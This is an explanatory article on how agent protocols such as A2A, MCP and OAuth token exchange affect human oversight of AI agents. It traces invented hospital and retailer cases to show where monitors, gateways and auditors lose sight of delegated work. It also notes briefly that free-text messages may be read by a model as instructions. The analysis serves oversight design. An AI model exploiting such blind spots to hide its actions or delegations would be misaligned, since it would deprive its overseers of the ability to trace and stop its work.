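# Does agent interoperability make AI systems easier or harder to oversee?

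## Agent interoperability, human oversight and the two precedents

Agent interoperability is the ability of AI agents from different developers to exchange information and act on it without custom integration for each pair. It affects human oversight because when an agent hands work to another company's agent, the first agent's owner can no longer see part of that work. Companies now connect agents through a handful of common protocols, and people who study these protocols disagree about whether they make agents easier or harder to watch and stop.

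*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a large language model that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through whatever tools it has and observes the outcome. A single prompt with a single answer does not count. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. It adds that the line between a protocol and a standard blurs in practice, since a protocol that enough people adopt becomes a standard even without official approval.

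The two most important protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. A2A, which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of its skills, address and login requirements. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives a result. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes the two protocols as complementary, with A2A working across organisations and MCP connecting agents to a company's own systems.

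Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent reads the card of a furniture maker's sales agent and orders 500 chairs, due by 1 March. The sales agent passes the delivery to a freight company's agent. The retailer is the principal, the party for whom the work is done, and the two hand-offs form a delegation chain. Three companies have taken part, possibly without any person reading any of the messages.

All three agents may follow the protocol and still get the order wrong, because one takes "deadline" to mean the day the chairs leave the factory and another the day they reach the shop. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, separates three layers: communication (whether agents can connect), syntax (whether their messages share a structure) and semantics (whether they mean the same thing by those messages). Protocols mostly settle the first two. Reid and colleagues call the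 remaining problem semantic divergence, and give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that two companies can fill in identically but understand differently. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, so an overseer who checks only that messages are well formed will not notice the problem until the chairs arrive late.

### Why common protocols arise

The first argument for a shared standard is that it reduces the integration work needed to connect many systems. Connecting n systems privately takes up to n(n − 1)/2 integrations, one for each pair. With a shared standard, each system implements the standard once, for a total of n implementations. The totals are equal for three systems, but 20 agents could need 190 private integrations, compared with 20 implementations of a shared standard. Adding a twenty-first agent would take up to 20 more private integrations, or one more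 implementation. Similarly, connecting 20 agents to 50 tools could take 1,000 private connectors (20 × 50), or 70 implementations of MCP (20 + 50).

These are upper limits, since few companies need to connect with all the others. Still, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that handing work between agents on different frameworks used to require new code for every pairing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that network effects also encourage adoption, because each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the others.

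A shared standard removes the work of building each connection separately, which is what the formula counts, but twenty agents can still form 190 pairs. When each integration had to be built, someone had to ask for it, pay for it and usually agree terms with the other company, so at least one person knew the link existed. An agent that finds a partner by reading its card creates a link that no one arranged or knew about.

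Governments and companies want agents to interoperate anyway. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, warned of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents could not work together reliably. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were cooperating on agent protocols for much the same reason. But Branscombe's *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026) lists at least half a dozen alternatives and additions to MCP and A2A, including three unrelated protocols that share the initials ACP, and quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter calling the situation "a land grab". Each extra standard reduces the saving from sharing one and gives an overseer another format to follow.

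### Who runs A2A and MCP, and who uses them

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. Anthropic co-founded it inside the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Google and others, and gave it MCP in December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the protocol moved to the new foundation in August 2026. The A2A project describes this as neutral governance that protects it from "single-vendor constraints".

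The foundation's rules protect against control by one vendor, but not against control by eight. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed its charter and membership rules. The charter caps platinum membership at eight companies, and all eight places are filled (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The gold members share a single board seat, and silver and associate members get none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto a change to the charter. Within MCP itself, two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority for life, and the community has no procedure for removing them. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which looks after most internet protocols, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly drawn contributors fills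 the leadership posts, and a petition from 20 eligible participants can start a recall.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP's leaders could decline to add functions that do not suit their employers, including security measures. They do not allege any abuse of this power. The leaders, a small group of company employees, would also have to agree before MCP could include an oversight hook, meaning a field, message or procedure for monitoring, auditing or stopping an agent.

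MCP is widely used. Agents get access to tools through programs called MCP servers, and Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach as many hosts. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports over 110 million downloads a month, but this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, found MCP support in 20 of 30 agents, including 12 of the 13 sold to enterprises.

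A2A's reach is harder to judge. The project counts over 150 organisations as backers, and the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds all support the protocol natively, but backing a standard takes little effort. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the software catalogue APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish an agent card, of which 258 conform to version 1.0.0 of the specification. A picture caption in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), a November 2026 explainer for the trade site PPC Land, states that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The caption doesn't name the firms, cite a study or define "use", so it deserves little weight on its own. It is also consistent with A2A having over 150 backers, because a company can support A2A in its products without handing any of its own work to outside agents.

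Interviews also support the lower number. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that agents rarely coordinated deliberately. They had yet to see an organisation connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The A2A project, however, reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Reid and colleagues consulted only a small selection of firms, and the A2A project has a product to promote, but the infrastructure for connecting agents is probably well ahead of its actual use.

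That would make this an easy time to add oversight features, and there may not be another. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, became a standard in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still defaulted to the unencrypted version. Bucknall and colleagues treat the internet's difficulty in adding security late as a lower bound on the difficulty agent protocols could face.

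### Four functions of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, attribute it, reconstruct it afterwards and intervene in time. A protocol can help with one of these without helping with another, so each should be considered separately.

In the example of the chairs, seeing means that someone at the retailer can tell, while the order is in progress, that the sales agent has brought in a freight company. Attributing means tying the freight booking to a particular agent, the company that runs it and the principal whose authority it used. Reconstructing means that if the chairs turn up in the wrong city, an investigator can tell from the records who sent what to whom, in what order and on what information. Intervening means stopping the order before the lorry leaves.

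Reid and colleagues divide the field somewhat differently. They use "oversight" to mean seeing and intervening, and treat attribution as a separate practice that may require reconstructing events afterwards. Seeing and intervening have to keep pace with the agents, and human reviewers can fall behind because agents act at machine speed and exchange more messages as their number grows. Attribution and reconstruction can wait for weeks, as long as the records survive and fit together. Intervention is also limited because, however closely an owner monitors its agent, it cannot on its own reverse a binding commitment the agent has made to another organisation.

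### One place to look, or more links that nobody watches

Bucknall and colleagues see agent protocols as an "opportunity for attribution, oversight, and certification". Zhou, Chai and colleagues go further in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models. They write that protocols turn fragile, ambiguous communication into "interoperable, governable exchange". For example, a monitoring team facing 190 private integrations may have to understand 190 message formats. With one format, the team can write one set of checks, and a company can send all its agents' outside traffic through a single gateway that logs messages and blocks the bad ones.

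The opposing claim is that a common protocol multiplies connections while leaving nobody in charge of the whole. Most of the argument for it comes from Reid and colleagues. Each organisation's logs, identity system and monitoring cover only its own operations and, by default, are not connected to anyone else's. The retailer has a record of its message to the furniture maker, and the freight company has a record of the booking, but neither can see the other's record. Some failures arise only from the interaction between organisations, which no single organisation's controls cover.

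Early experience gives this some support. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put parts of an internal assistant behind A2A and described the results in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking a question or enough provenance for someone else to check the answer. This is one company's account, but Eon would choose A2A again, and the foundation that hosts the protocol published the account. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance. However, one of the four is called Traceability, so that finding depends on a fairly narrow definition of governance.

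The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to. A shared protocol can create an opportunity for oversight without providing it by default. Whether oversight follows depends on which oversight hooks the standard requires and whether anyone switches them on. The answer also depends on what interoperability is compared with. If a shared protocol replaces private integrations that would have existed anyway, overseers probably gain, because they have one format to deal with instead of many. But if it creates links that nobody would otherwise have paid to build, the fair comparison is with no connection at all, and overseers have more to watch.

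Who governs the agents changes the answer too. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum of common governance that binds any two agents:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent, and can inspect or switch off any of them.
- Federated governance: several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. Each controls only its own, and trust runs through the agreement or through a platform that sets the terms.
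- Open environments: no central authority exists, so an agent's owner has to verify a stranger's agent or distrust it.

An organisation moves from one setting to another by changing where it deploys, which requires no new technology. The chair order is federated if the retailer and the furniture maker have a standing contract, but not if the purchasing agent found the card on the open web, even if the messages are identical.

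### Health records and military links

Organisations that do not control one another were exchanging machine-readable messages long before AI agents existed, and two groups of standards for these exchanges have been in use for a particularly long time.

In health care, the standards body HL7 has published message formats since the late 1980s. Hospital systems use them to notify one another of events such as an admission or a laboratory result. Its newer standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), lets software request particular parts of a patient's record over the web. In the United States, health organisations that join exchange networks such as Carequality and TEFCA answer one another's record requests under common rules.

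The military counterpart is the tactical data link. Link 16, which the United States and its NATO allies use, shares the positions and identities of aircraft and ships over an encrypted radio network in a fixed message format. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is narrower. One craft sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly one returns a valid reply. A craft that doesn't reply may be hostile, civilian, or an ally with a broken transponder.

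Both precedents are useful because they involve the same four functions. A hospital that answers a record request has to decide whether to believe the stated reason for it, and a ship's crew has to decide whether a shared label on a screen is right. Mistakes can expose patients' records or kill people, so regulators, courts and military boards have investigated them in detail. Agent protocols don't yet have a comparable body of investigations.

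The analogy is weaker in two respects. First, Link 16 and the older HL7 formats define their message types and most of their fields in advance, whereas an A2A message can carry free text, which the receiving model may misread or treat as an instruction. Second, the older systems restrict who takes part, whereas anyone with a web address can publish an agent card. Military operators train for years and their equipment needs cryptographic keys, and health networks vet organisations before admitting them. Both precedents are what Reid and colleagues call federated, and neither offers much guidance about open environments. Bucknall and colleagues add that any comparison with older technology is difficult because developers replace the models underneath agents every few months, which changes the weaknesses a protocol has to allow for.

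These differences mostly make the precedents' failures a better guide to agents than their successes. If oversight failed in a health network or on a data link, with fixed formats and vetted members, the same cause should create at least as much trouble among agents that have neither. Where oversight succeeded, the reason may have been the vetting or the training rather than the standard.

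## What an exchange between agents reveals to an observer

A hospital wants to book an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The patient's insurer pays for such scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy, so the hospital's scheduling agent asks the insurer's agent for approval. The insurer's agent needs evidence of the physiotherapy and asks the agent of a third company, which retrieves medical records. The records agent calls a tool through MCP, and the tool queries a FHIR server at the patient's physiotherapy clinic.

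This case is invented, but each step follows the current protocols. The patient had six weeks of treatment, from 6 October to 17 November 2026. On 1 December the insurer's agent refuses the scan anyway. The hospital's staff want to know why, but they have only the messages their own agent sent and received.

### The agent card and the login

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules for the first two hand-offs. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) says that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026 and summarizes the protocol as four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact (the result of a task).

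The hospital's agent starts by fetching the insurer's card from a fixed address on the insurer's website. In simplified form, the card looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Scan approval agent",
  "description": "Decides requests for approval of imaging",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Insurance" },
  "version": "3.2",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://insurer.example/a2a", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
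  ],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "approve-imaging", "description": "Approves or refuses MRI and CT scans" }
  ]
}
```

Anyone, including a regulator, can read a public card. But the provider field is optional, so a card can be valid without naming the company that runs the agent. The card also has no standard field for the model behind the agent, the tools it can call or the companies it passes work to. Skills are names, tags and free-text descriptions, and Ghumare points out that the protocol gives them no fixed meaning. A regulator who wanted to find every agent that decides insurance claims would have to interpret each description.

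An agent may also give logged-in callers a fuller card, and may vary that card by caller. The regulator's copy may therefore lack skills listed on the card the hospital's agent received.

The card lists the accepted login methods. The hospital's agent obtains a credential outside A2A and sends it in the HTTP header of each request. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that the message body carries no identity. An archive of message bodies would therefore not show who sent them.

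A2A also requires encrypted connections in production, so a network operator between the hospital and the insurer can see that the two are communicating but can't read the messages. A gateway can read them only if a company arranges for the encrypted connection to end there.

### The message, the task and the result

The hospital's agent now sends its request:

```json
{
  "messageId": "m-1",
  "parts": [
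    { "text": "Please approve an MRI of the left knee. The pain has not improved with physiotherapy." },
    { "data": { "memberId": "8841", "procedure": "knee MRI", "urgent": false } }
  ]
}
```

The insurer's agent can answer in two ways. It can reply with a single message, which ends the matter and leaves no task to follow. Or it can create a task, with an identifier and a state that the hospital can look up later. The receiving agent makes this choice, so it also decides how much the sender can track. Here it creates a task:

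```json
{
  "id": "auth-771",
  "contextId": "ctx-19",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:20:00Z"
  }
}
```

The state field has nine possible values. "Submitted" and "working" mean the task is under way. "Input required" and "authorisation required" mean it has paused until someone supplies the input or authorisation. "Completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" are final, and "unspecified" means the state is unknown. The hospital can ask to cancel the task while it is running, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the request will succeed.

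The hospital sees the status "working" whether the insurer's agent is reading the request, applying the insurer's rules, waiting for the records company or repeating the same failed step. With default settings, the hospital may not see even that status, because the call returns only when the task finishes or pauses.

A pause for authorisation could reveal a little more. If the records agent needed the patient's consent, it could pause its task, the insurer's agent could pause in turn, and the request would reach the hospital. The hospital would then learn that some further step needed permission. However, the explanation is ordinarily free text, and the insurer's agent does not have to name the records company. Under the project's 2025 guidance, agents were also meant to use "input required" for missing credentials. The separate authorisation state now lets software distinguish a question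 from a request for authority.

In this case nothing pauses, and the hospital's agent receives an artifact:

```json
{
  "artifactId": "a-1",
  "parts": [
    { "data": { "decision": "refused" } },
    { "text": "The physiotherapy requirement has not been met." }
  ]
}
```

The core protocol requires an artifact to have an identifier and some content, but not to list the evidence behind the result. The task's history may not show that evidence either, since the agent that runs the task decides which messages to keep. Under the specification, clients shouldn't rely on finding a message in the history unless the two sides have agreed on this separately.

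The hospital's agent could have followed the task by polling (repeatedly asking for the current state), holding a connection open to receive a stream of updates, or registering a web address to which the insurer's agent sends notifications. These methods differ in speed and reliability, but they all deliver the same states, messages and artifacts, so faster updates would not have explained the refusal.

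Two features do help the hospital's staff. Several clients may watch one task, and each must receive the same events in the same order, so a supervisor's dashboard can show the same updates the scheduling agent receives. Version 1.0 also added a way to list tasks, which Ghumare says makes the protocol suitable for "an operations console" and not just a single exchange. The hospital can list the tasks at the insurer that it is entitled to see and pick out those still running. But a client that loses its connection may miss status messages. Notifications also arrive as separate requests from the insurer, so a gateway that handles only the hospital's outgoing traffic will miss them.

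### The steps that the hospital cannot see

While the hospital's screen showed "working", the insurer's agent sent this message to the records agent:

```json
{
  "messageId": "m-9",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please send the recent physiotherapy notes for member 8841." }
  ]
}
```

This is a new A2A exchange, in which the insurer's agent is the client. The records agent creates a task with its own identifier, say "rec-305". No mandatory field connects "rec-305" to "auth-771". A message may list related tasks, but it doesn't have to. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends passing on shared trace identifiers, which an investigator could use to join the two sets of logs, but this is also optional.

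The records agent next turns to MCP. An MCP client can ask a server for a list of its tools, with a description of each and the format of its inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the agent's software sends the call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_clinic_notes",
    "arguments": {
      "patient": "8841",
      "type": "physiotherapy",
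      "since": "2026-11-01"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientInfo": { "name": "records-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The mistake is in the "since" argument. The records agent took "recent" to mean the last 30 days, so it asked for notes from 1 November onwards and missed nearly four of the six weeks. The tool then turned the call into an ordinary FHIR query:

```text
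GET /DocumentReference?patient=8841&date=ge2026-11-01
```

The clinic's server answered correctly. The records agent returned the notes it had found, the insurer's agent counted less than three weeks of treatment, and the refusal followed. Every message was valid, but none that reached the hospital contained the date.

The MCP call is easier to check than the A2A message that led to it, because it names one tool and gives its arguments in a declared format. A gateway at the records company could apply a rule such as "search at least 90 days back". But it could not see everything the tool does, because MCP covers the call and the result, not the tool's FHIR query. A tool that fetched the patient's entire record and returned only the physiotherapy notes would look the same to the agent as one that fetched only those notes.

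MCP removed sessions in 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Previously, a client opened a session with a server, received a session identifier and included it in every later request (Dash, *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, 2026). Now every request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. Clients "should" also identify themselves, but this is not required.

This makes some monitoring easier and some harder. A gateway can interpret a single request without seeing the opening handshake, and it can read the routing information from the HTTP headers without parsing the body. But the session identifier that grouped an agent's calls is gone. A server that still needs to connect several calls now issues its own reference, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument, so a monitoring team has to learn which argument that is for each server. Model Context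 Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* also deprecates MCP's logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to their clients, though companies can still log calls themselves.

### Who sees what

The table follows the example from the card to the clinic. The sender is the party that starts each step. The gateway column assumes that the link has a gateway that can decrypt the traffic. The auditor is an outsider, such as a regulator, who can ask companies for any records they have kept.

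| Step | Sender | Receiver | Gateway on that link | Outside auditor | Hidden from everyone outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Hospital: the public card and any fuller one | Insurer: the request for it | Card and request | Today's public card | Model, tools, subcontractors |
| Authentication | Hospital: the credential it sends | Insurer: the credential and the account behind it | The credential | Login records, if kept | How the agent decides what a caller may do |
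| Message | Hospital: text and data | Insurer: the same | The same | Copies, if kept | What the hospital's agent considered and left out |
| Task state | Hospital: the state and any status message | Insurer: the same | The same | The last state, if the insurer kept the task | Reasoning, memory, tool calls, waiting for other agents |
| Artifact | Insurer: the decision and any explanation | Hospital: the same | The same, but only the link if the result is a linked file | Copies, if kept | The rules applied and the evidence weighed |
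| Streaming and notifications | Insurer: the updates it sends | Hospital: those that arrive | Those that take this route | Delivery logs, if kept | Work between updates |
| Request for records | Insurer: text and data | Records company: the same | The same | Copies, once the auditor knows that the records company took part | How the records agent read "recent" |
| MCP tool call | Records company: tool, arguments and result | Tool operator: the same | The same | Copies, if kept | Why the agent chose that tool and date |
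| FHIR query | Tool operator: query and result | Clinic: the same | The same | The clinic's access log, if kept | How the tool filters what it returns |

In the last column, "hidden" means that the protocol doesn't carry the information outside the company that runs the agent. That company can record the agent's prompts, tool calls and written reasoning, and may well do so.

An auditor with legal powers could eventually obtain nearly everything in the other columns, but would have to know whom to ask. The hospital can identify the insurer, but only the insurer can identify the records company.

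### The opacity principle

A2A hides agents' internal workings by design. Under a principle its specification calls "opaque execution", agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The project's introductory page, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, justifies this on grounds of security and intellectual property.

The insurer would have good reasons to want its agent to be opaque. Its approval rules are a trade secret, and a hospital that could read the agent's reasoning might learn to word its requests so that they pass. The agent's memory may contain details of other patients, which the hospital has no right to see. A list of the agent's internal tools would help an attacker. Opacity also keeps the companies independent, so the insurer can replace its model or software without asking the hospital to change anything. Sharing plans and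 memories would require a common format, and every supplier would have to build its agents around it.

These arguments justify keeping the insurer's reasoning and memory from the hospital, but they do little to justify hiding the fact that a third company read the patient's notes. Naming that company would reveal nothing about the approval rules and would show an investigator where to look next. Some businesses treat their suppliers as confidential, but that is mainly a reason to tell the regulator instead of the hospital.

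A2A has no standard way to make that distinction. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the gateway vendor API7, lists three actors in the protocol's core concepts, none of them an overseer: a user, a client acting for the user and a server that exposes the remote agent. Under the principle, agents need not share their internals, but they may, so the insurer is free to open its records to a regulator. It and every other company in the chain would have to arrange this outside the core protocol.

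Companies may need that information themselves. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) proposes changes to A2A for enterprise use and argues that enterprises must trace "the entire interaction history of agents" to satisfy auditors. The hospital can trace its own agent's exchanges but not the full history of its request.

### Fields that software can check and text that it must interpret

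Being able to see an exchange is of limited use if nobody can process it. Software can check structured fields with fixed rules, such as counting the tasks that have been "working" for over an hour or flagging any refusal that arrives within a second. A person or another model has to interpret free text, and can get it wrong. The word "recent" would have passed almost any automatic check. If the insurer's agent had sent a start date of 1 October in a data field, the records agent would have had nothing to interpret, and a simple rule could have compared that date with the one in the tool call.

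A2A leaves most of this to the companies. It fixes the format of identifiers, states and timestamps, but a message may contain text, a file, a link or arbitrary structured data, whose fields the two sides may understand differently. In the specification's own example of structured exchange, a client asks for a list of support tickets in a set format, and the agent returns the list as a string of code inside a text field. A monitor that looked only at data fields would miss it. When a message contains a link, a gateway that logs the message records the address but not the file, and the address may stop working.

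A monitor also has to handle more than one version of the A2A protocol. The 2025 versions wrote a state as "working", while version 1.0 uses "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The 2025 versions also labelled each piece of content with a "kind" field, which version 1.0 removed. A rule written for one format can silently fail on the other. Both formats are in use. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) date the connector's move to version 1.0 to August, while Corti's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation for a health-care AI service, specifies version 0.3.

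### Extensions, and why an optional one gives no assurance

Developers can add fields to A2A without changing the core protocol. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, present extensions as a way to add functions for a particular domain, and to let clients ask for things that remote agents should support. Suppose that health-care companies wrote an extension for disclosing delegation. It would work in three steps:

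1. The insurer lists the extension in its agent card, under a web address that serves as the extension's unique name.
2. The hospital's agent includes that address in a header of its request, to show that it wants to use the extension.
3. The insurer's agent adds the extra information to its reply, labelled with the same address.

The addition might look like this:

```json
"metadata": {
  "https://health.example/delegation/v1": {
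    "passedTo": "Example Records Ltd",
    "purpose": "physiotherapy notes"
  }
}
```

With this information, the hospital's staff would have known whom to call about the refusal. But if a client asks for an extension that the agent doesn't support, the specification recommends that the agent ignore the extension and carry on, so the scan request would go through without the field and without an error. A missing field could then mean that the insurer delegated nothing, or that its agent doesn't support the extension. The hospital can rule out the second explanation only by checking the agent's card, and even a card that lists the extension doesn't prove that the agent fills in the field every time.

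An agent can mark an extension as required in its card, and *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists such declarations among the improvements. But the requirement applies only to agents that call it. The insurer can turn away clients that don't declare support for an extension, while the hospital has no equivalent flag to bind the insurer. It can only refuse to deal with agents whose cards lack the extension, which is difficult if the patient has just one insurer. Declaring support is also easy, because the protocol checks only that the declaration is there and can't check whether the disclosures are true or complete.

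Optional extensions let companies try out new fields without breaking older agents. Under the specification, successful extensions can also become part of the core. Until that happens, each pair of agents decides whether to use them. The insurer might disclose its use of the records company, while the records company, which never agreed to the extension, passes the search to a fifth company and tells no one.

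## Identity, delegated authority and stated purpose

The physiotherapy clinic in the scan example answered a query from a tool whose operator it may never have heard of. Suppose the clinic's privacy officer later checks the access log and wants to know whether the clinic should have answered. The officer must answer four questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Answer in the scan case | Evidence |
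|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The records company's agent | A credential that belongs to that agent alone |
| For whom? | The insurer, which was handling the hospital's request | A record of each hand-off |
| With what permission? | To read one patient's physiotherapy notes | The permissions attached to the request, and the consent or law behind them |
| For what purpose? | To decide whether to pay for a scan | The requester's own statement |

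Cryptography can help with agents, hand-offs and permissions. It can also prove who stated a purpose, but not that the statement is true.

### When an agent uses a person's login

Dana Cole, a scheduling clerk at the hospital, has given her agent her own password. The hospital's record system logs these lines:

```text
10:14:02  user=d.cole  read    patient=8841
10:14:09  user=d.cole  read    patient=2207
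10:14:31  user=d.cole  update  patient=8841
```

Cole opened patient 8841's record while she was on the phone. Her agent opened patient 2207's record and then changed 8841's. The log doesn't show which of them made each request, because the system records only the account used, and all three requests came from Cole's. If the change turns out to be wrong, Cole can truthfully deny making it, but a clerk who made the same mistake by hand could blame an agent just as easily.

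The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes this kind of credential sharing as the most pressing security threat to agent systems. The foundation maintains login standards used across the web. Members of its working group report that private equity firms have assistants that use a partner's login to read email and files, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. They name no firms and give no counts, so their reports show that credential sharing occurs in sensitive work, but not how common it is. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes the practice as common. It warns that agents running under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a particular party took an action it later denies.

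Sharing a login also weakens the hospital's rate limits and anomaly detection, which rely on each account belonging to one person with fairly steady habits. When a clerk and an agent share an account, its activity matches neither one's usual pattern, so a thief who steals it is harder to spot.

Static API keys, which programs send in place of a password, have a similar weakness: anyone who obtains the key can use it. Many access tokens work the same way, but they expire. The OpenID Foundation's members have seen companies store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents, and the foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent work. Developers can also tie a token to a secret key the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

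Agents that work through the screen are harder to distinguish from their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent controlling a browser bypasses the permission checks that companies built for APIs. The website receives clicks that appear to come from a logged-in person.

NIST, the OpenID Foundation and the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, all favour giving agents their own identities. The hospital's log could then show "scheduling-agent for d.cole".

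Companies still have to decide what counts as one agent. Two agents built on the same model can behave differently under different instructions, and the OpenID Foundation says there is no standard way to represent the difference. If Cole's agent starts three helpers for three patients, the hospital could issue one identity or four. A single long-lived identity builds up a history an overseer can search. A fresh identity for each task shows which run went wrong and limits what a thief gains by stealing it, but it is of little use later unless the hospital also records which agent it belonged to. South and colleagues add that an agent may alternate between acting for a user and working independently, so the log should also show which it was doing.

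Identifying agents can also reduce people's privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identification implies for the people agents act for. If a patient's personal agent had a permanent identifier, every clinic and pharmacy it contacted could use that identifier to recognise the patient and match their records with the others'. An overseer often needs only the name of the company responsible for the agent.

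### Delegation over one hop

OAuth is the usual way to give software limited access without sharing a password. An authorisation server manages a company's permissions and issues tokens, which are pieces of signed data that list what the holder may do. The IETF's 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* lets a program swap one token for another. The new token can allow impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, or delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for the user.

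Delegation to the hospital's scheduling agent could work like this:

1. Cole logs in, and the agent receives a token that names her.
2. The agent sends that token to the hospital's authorisation server, together with another that proves its own identity, and asks for access to the insurer's approval service.
3. The server checks whether this agent may act for Cole, and issues a new token.
4. The agent sends the new token to the insurer, whose system checks the signature and expiry time and logs both names.

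In simplified form, the new token contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://insurer.example",
  "sub": "d.cole",
  "scope": "request-imaging-approval",
  "exp": 1796120700,
  "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" field names the token's issuer, and "aud" names the service that should accept it. The "sub" field names the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" names the acting party. The "scope" field lists the permission, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 10:25 on 1 December 2026.

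Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token, and the insurer would see only Cole. The standard allows tokens with or without the field, so a company can adopt token exchange and still produce logs that don't distinguish agents from the people they act for.

### Delegation over three hops

If each company between Cole and the records company's search tool exchanged the token it received for a new one, the tool could receive this:

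```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.records.example",
  "aud": "https://search-tool.example",
  "sub": "d.cole",
  "scope": "find-physiotherapy-notes",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "approval-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" names the current actor, and each one nested inside it names the previous actor. The tool's operator could therefore trace the request back to Cole through three companies' agents. However, the standard treats earlier actors as information only, so a service deciding whether to allow the request should consider only the subject and the current actor.

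The chain can easily break at the next step. If the tool's operator queries the clinic under its own login, the clinic logs only the operator's name. The OpenID Foundation describes a similar four-hop request in which the final service may be told only that the request came from "Agent D", not who started it.

A company may also have a good reason to start a new chain. The insurer wants the notes for its own decision about payment, so its agent is arguably no longer acting for Cole. Under the IETF standard, a party that acts on its own behalf is neither delegating nor impersonating. The insurer could therefore name itself as the subject of a new token, which would be accurate but would hide the hospital's request from everyone further down the chain.

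Even companies that want to preserve the full chain of actors lack common rules for doing so. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the 2020 standard permits nested actors but doesn't define how to preserve, extend, disclose or validate the path across several exchanges. They propose six profiles, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it. Partial disclosure could let a company keep a supplier confidential, but an auditor would then need another way to find the missing names. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that the existing standards have no consistent way to classify the actors. A reader who sees the name "scheduling-agent" may have no reliable way to tell whether it belongs to an AI agent, a person or an ordinary program.

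A complete chain can also be false, because the records company's server signed the whole token above, including the parts about the hospital and the insurer. McGuinness explains in *OAuth Actor Receipts* that without separately signed evidence of the earlier hops, the reader depends on the current issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. A careless or dishonest records company could drop the insurer's agent or invent a hospital. McGuinness proposes adding receipts that would let the reader check earlier hops independently, though the reader would still have to decide which signers to trust.

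Permission is a separate problem, because Cole can't delegate a power she doesn't have. She may ask for approval of a scan, but that doesn't entitle her to read another clinic's notes. That right must come from something else, such as the patient's consent or the law. An accurate delegation chain shows who passed the request to whom, but not whether any of them was entitled to read the notes.

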